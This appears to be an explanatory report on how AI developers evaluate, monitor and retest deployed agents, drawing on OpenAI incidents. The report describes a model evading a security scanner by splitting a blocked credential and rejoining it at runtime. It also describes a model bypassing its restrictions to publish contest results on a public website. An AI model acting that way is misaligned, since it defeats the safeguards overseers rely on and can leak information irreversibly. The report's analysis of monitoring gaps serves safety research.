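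In one of the incidents that prompted OpenAI's new evaluations, a security scanner blocked the model from using a login credential. The model split the credential into two pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner didn't detect it. A test that judged each action separately could miss this. OpenAI therefore argues that evaluation tasks should resemble real use in length as well as content. It found that models that improved on tests based on incidents also behaved more safely in use.

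OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low in severity. The replays were imperfect because the model did not always try the same thing again and OpenAI could not recreate every environment exactly. Because the evaluations started from failures that had already occurred, they protect well against a repeat but less well against an ability that no agent has yet used.

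Some incidents cannot be undone. The model was supposed to post its results from a programming contest only on an internal Slack channel, but it bypassed its restrictions and submitted them to a public website. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and several later record-breaking entries used it. This leak did little harm, but leaked instructions for a cyberattack could do more. Once a developer has released a model's weights, it can no longer withdraw the model or monitor everyone who uses it.

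Monitoring agents instead of testing them also costs money. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. Monitoring records what agents do, which may reveal little about what they could do. For example, an agent that has learned to operate laboratory equipment safely might be equally able to use it for something dangerous, but its records would look harmless until somebody asked it to do so.

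Retesting would fill part of this gap if it happened soon enough. Agent A in the example crosses the threshold at its twelfth episode. At one episode a day, that takes less than two weeks, whereas Anthropic's regular reports can be six months apart. At ten episodes a day, it crosses the threshold on the second day. Many copies sharing their notes could cross it even sooner.

A developer could instead schedule retests by the amount of practice. If the evaluation before release covered twenty episodes, the developer could test again when agents in use approached that number, starting the test from copies of their saved notes. If customers refused to share notes that describe their own systems, the developer would have to recreate the practice on a similar interface, or limit how much experience an agent may keep until the developer has done so.
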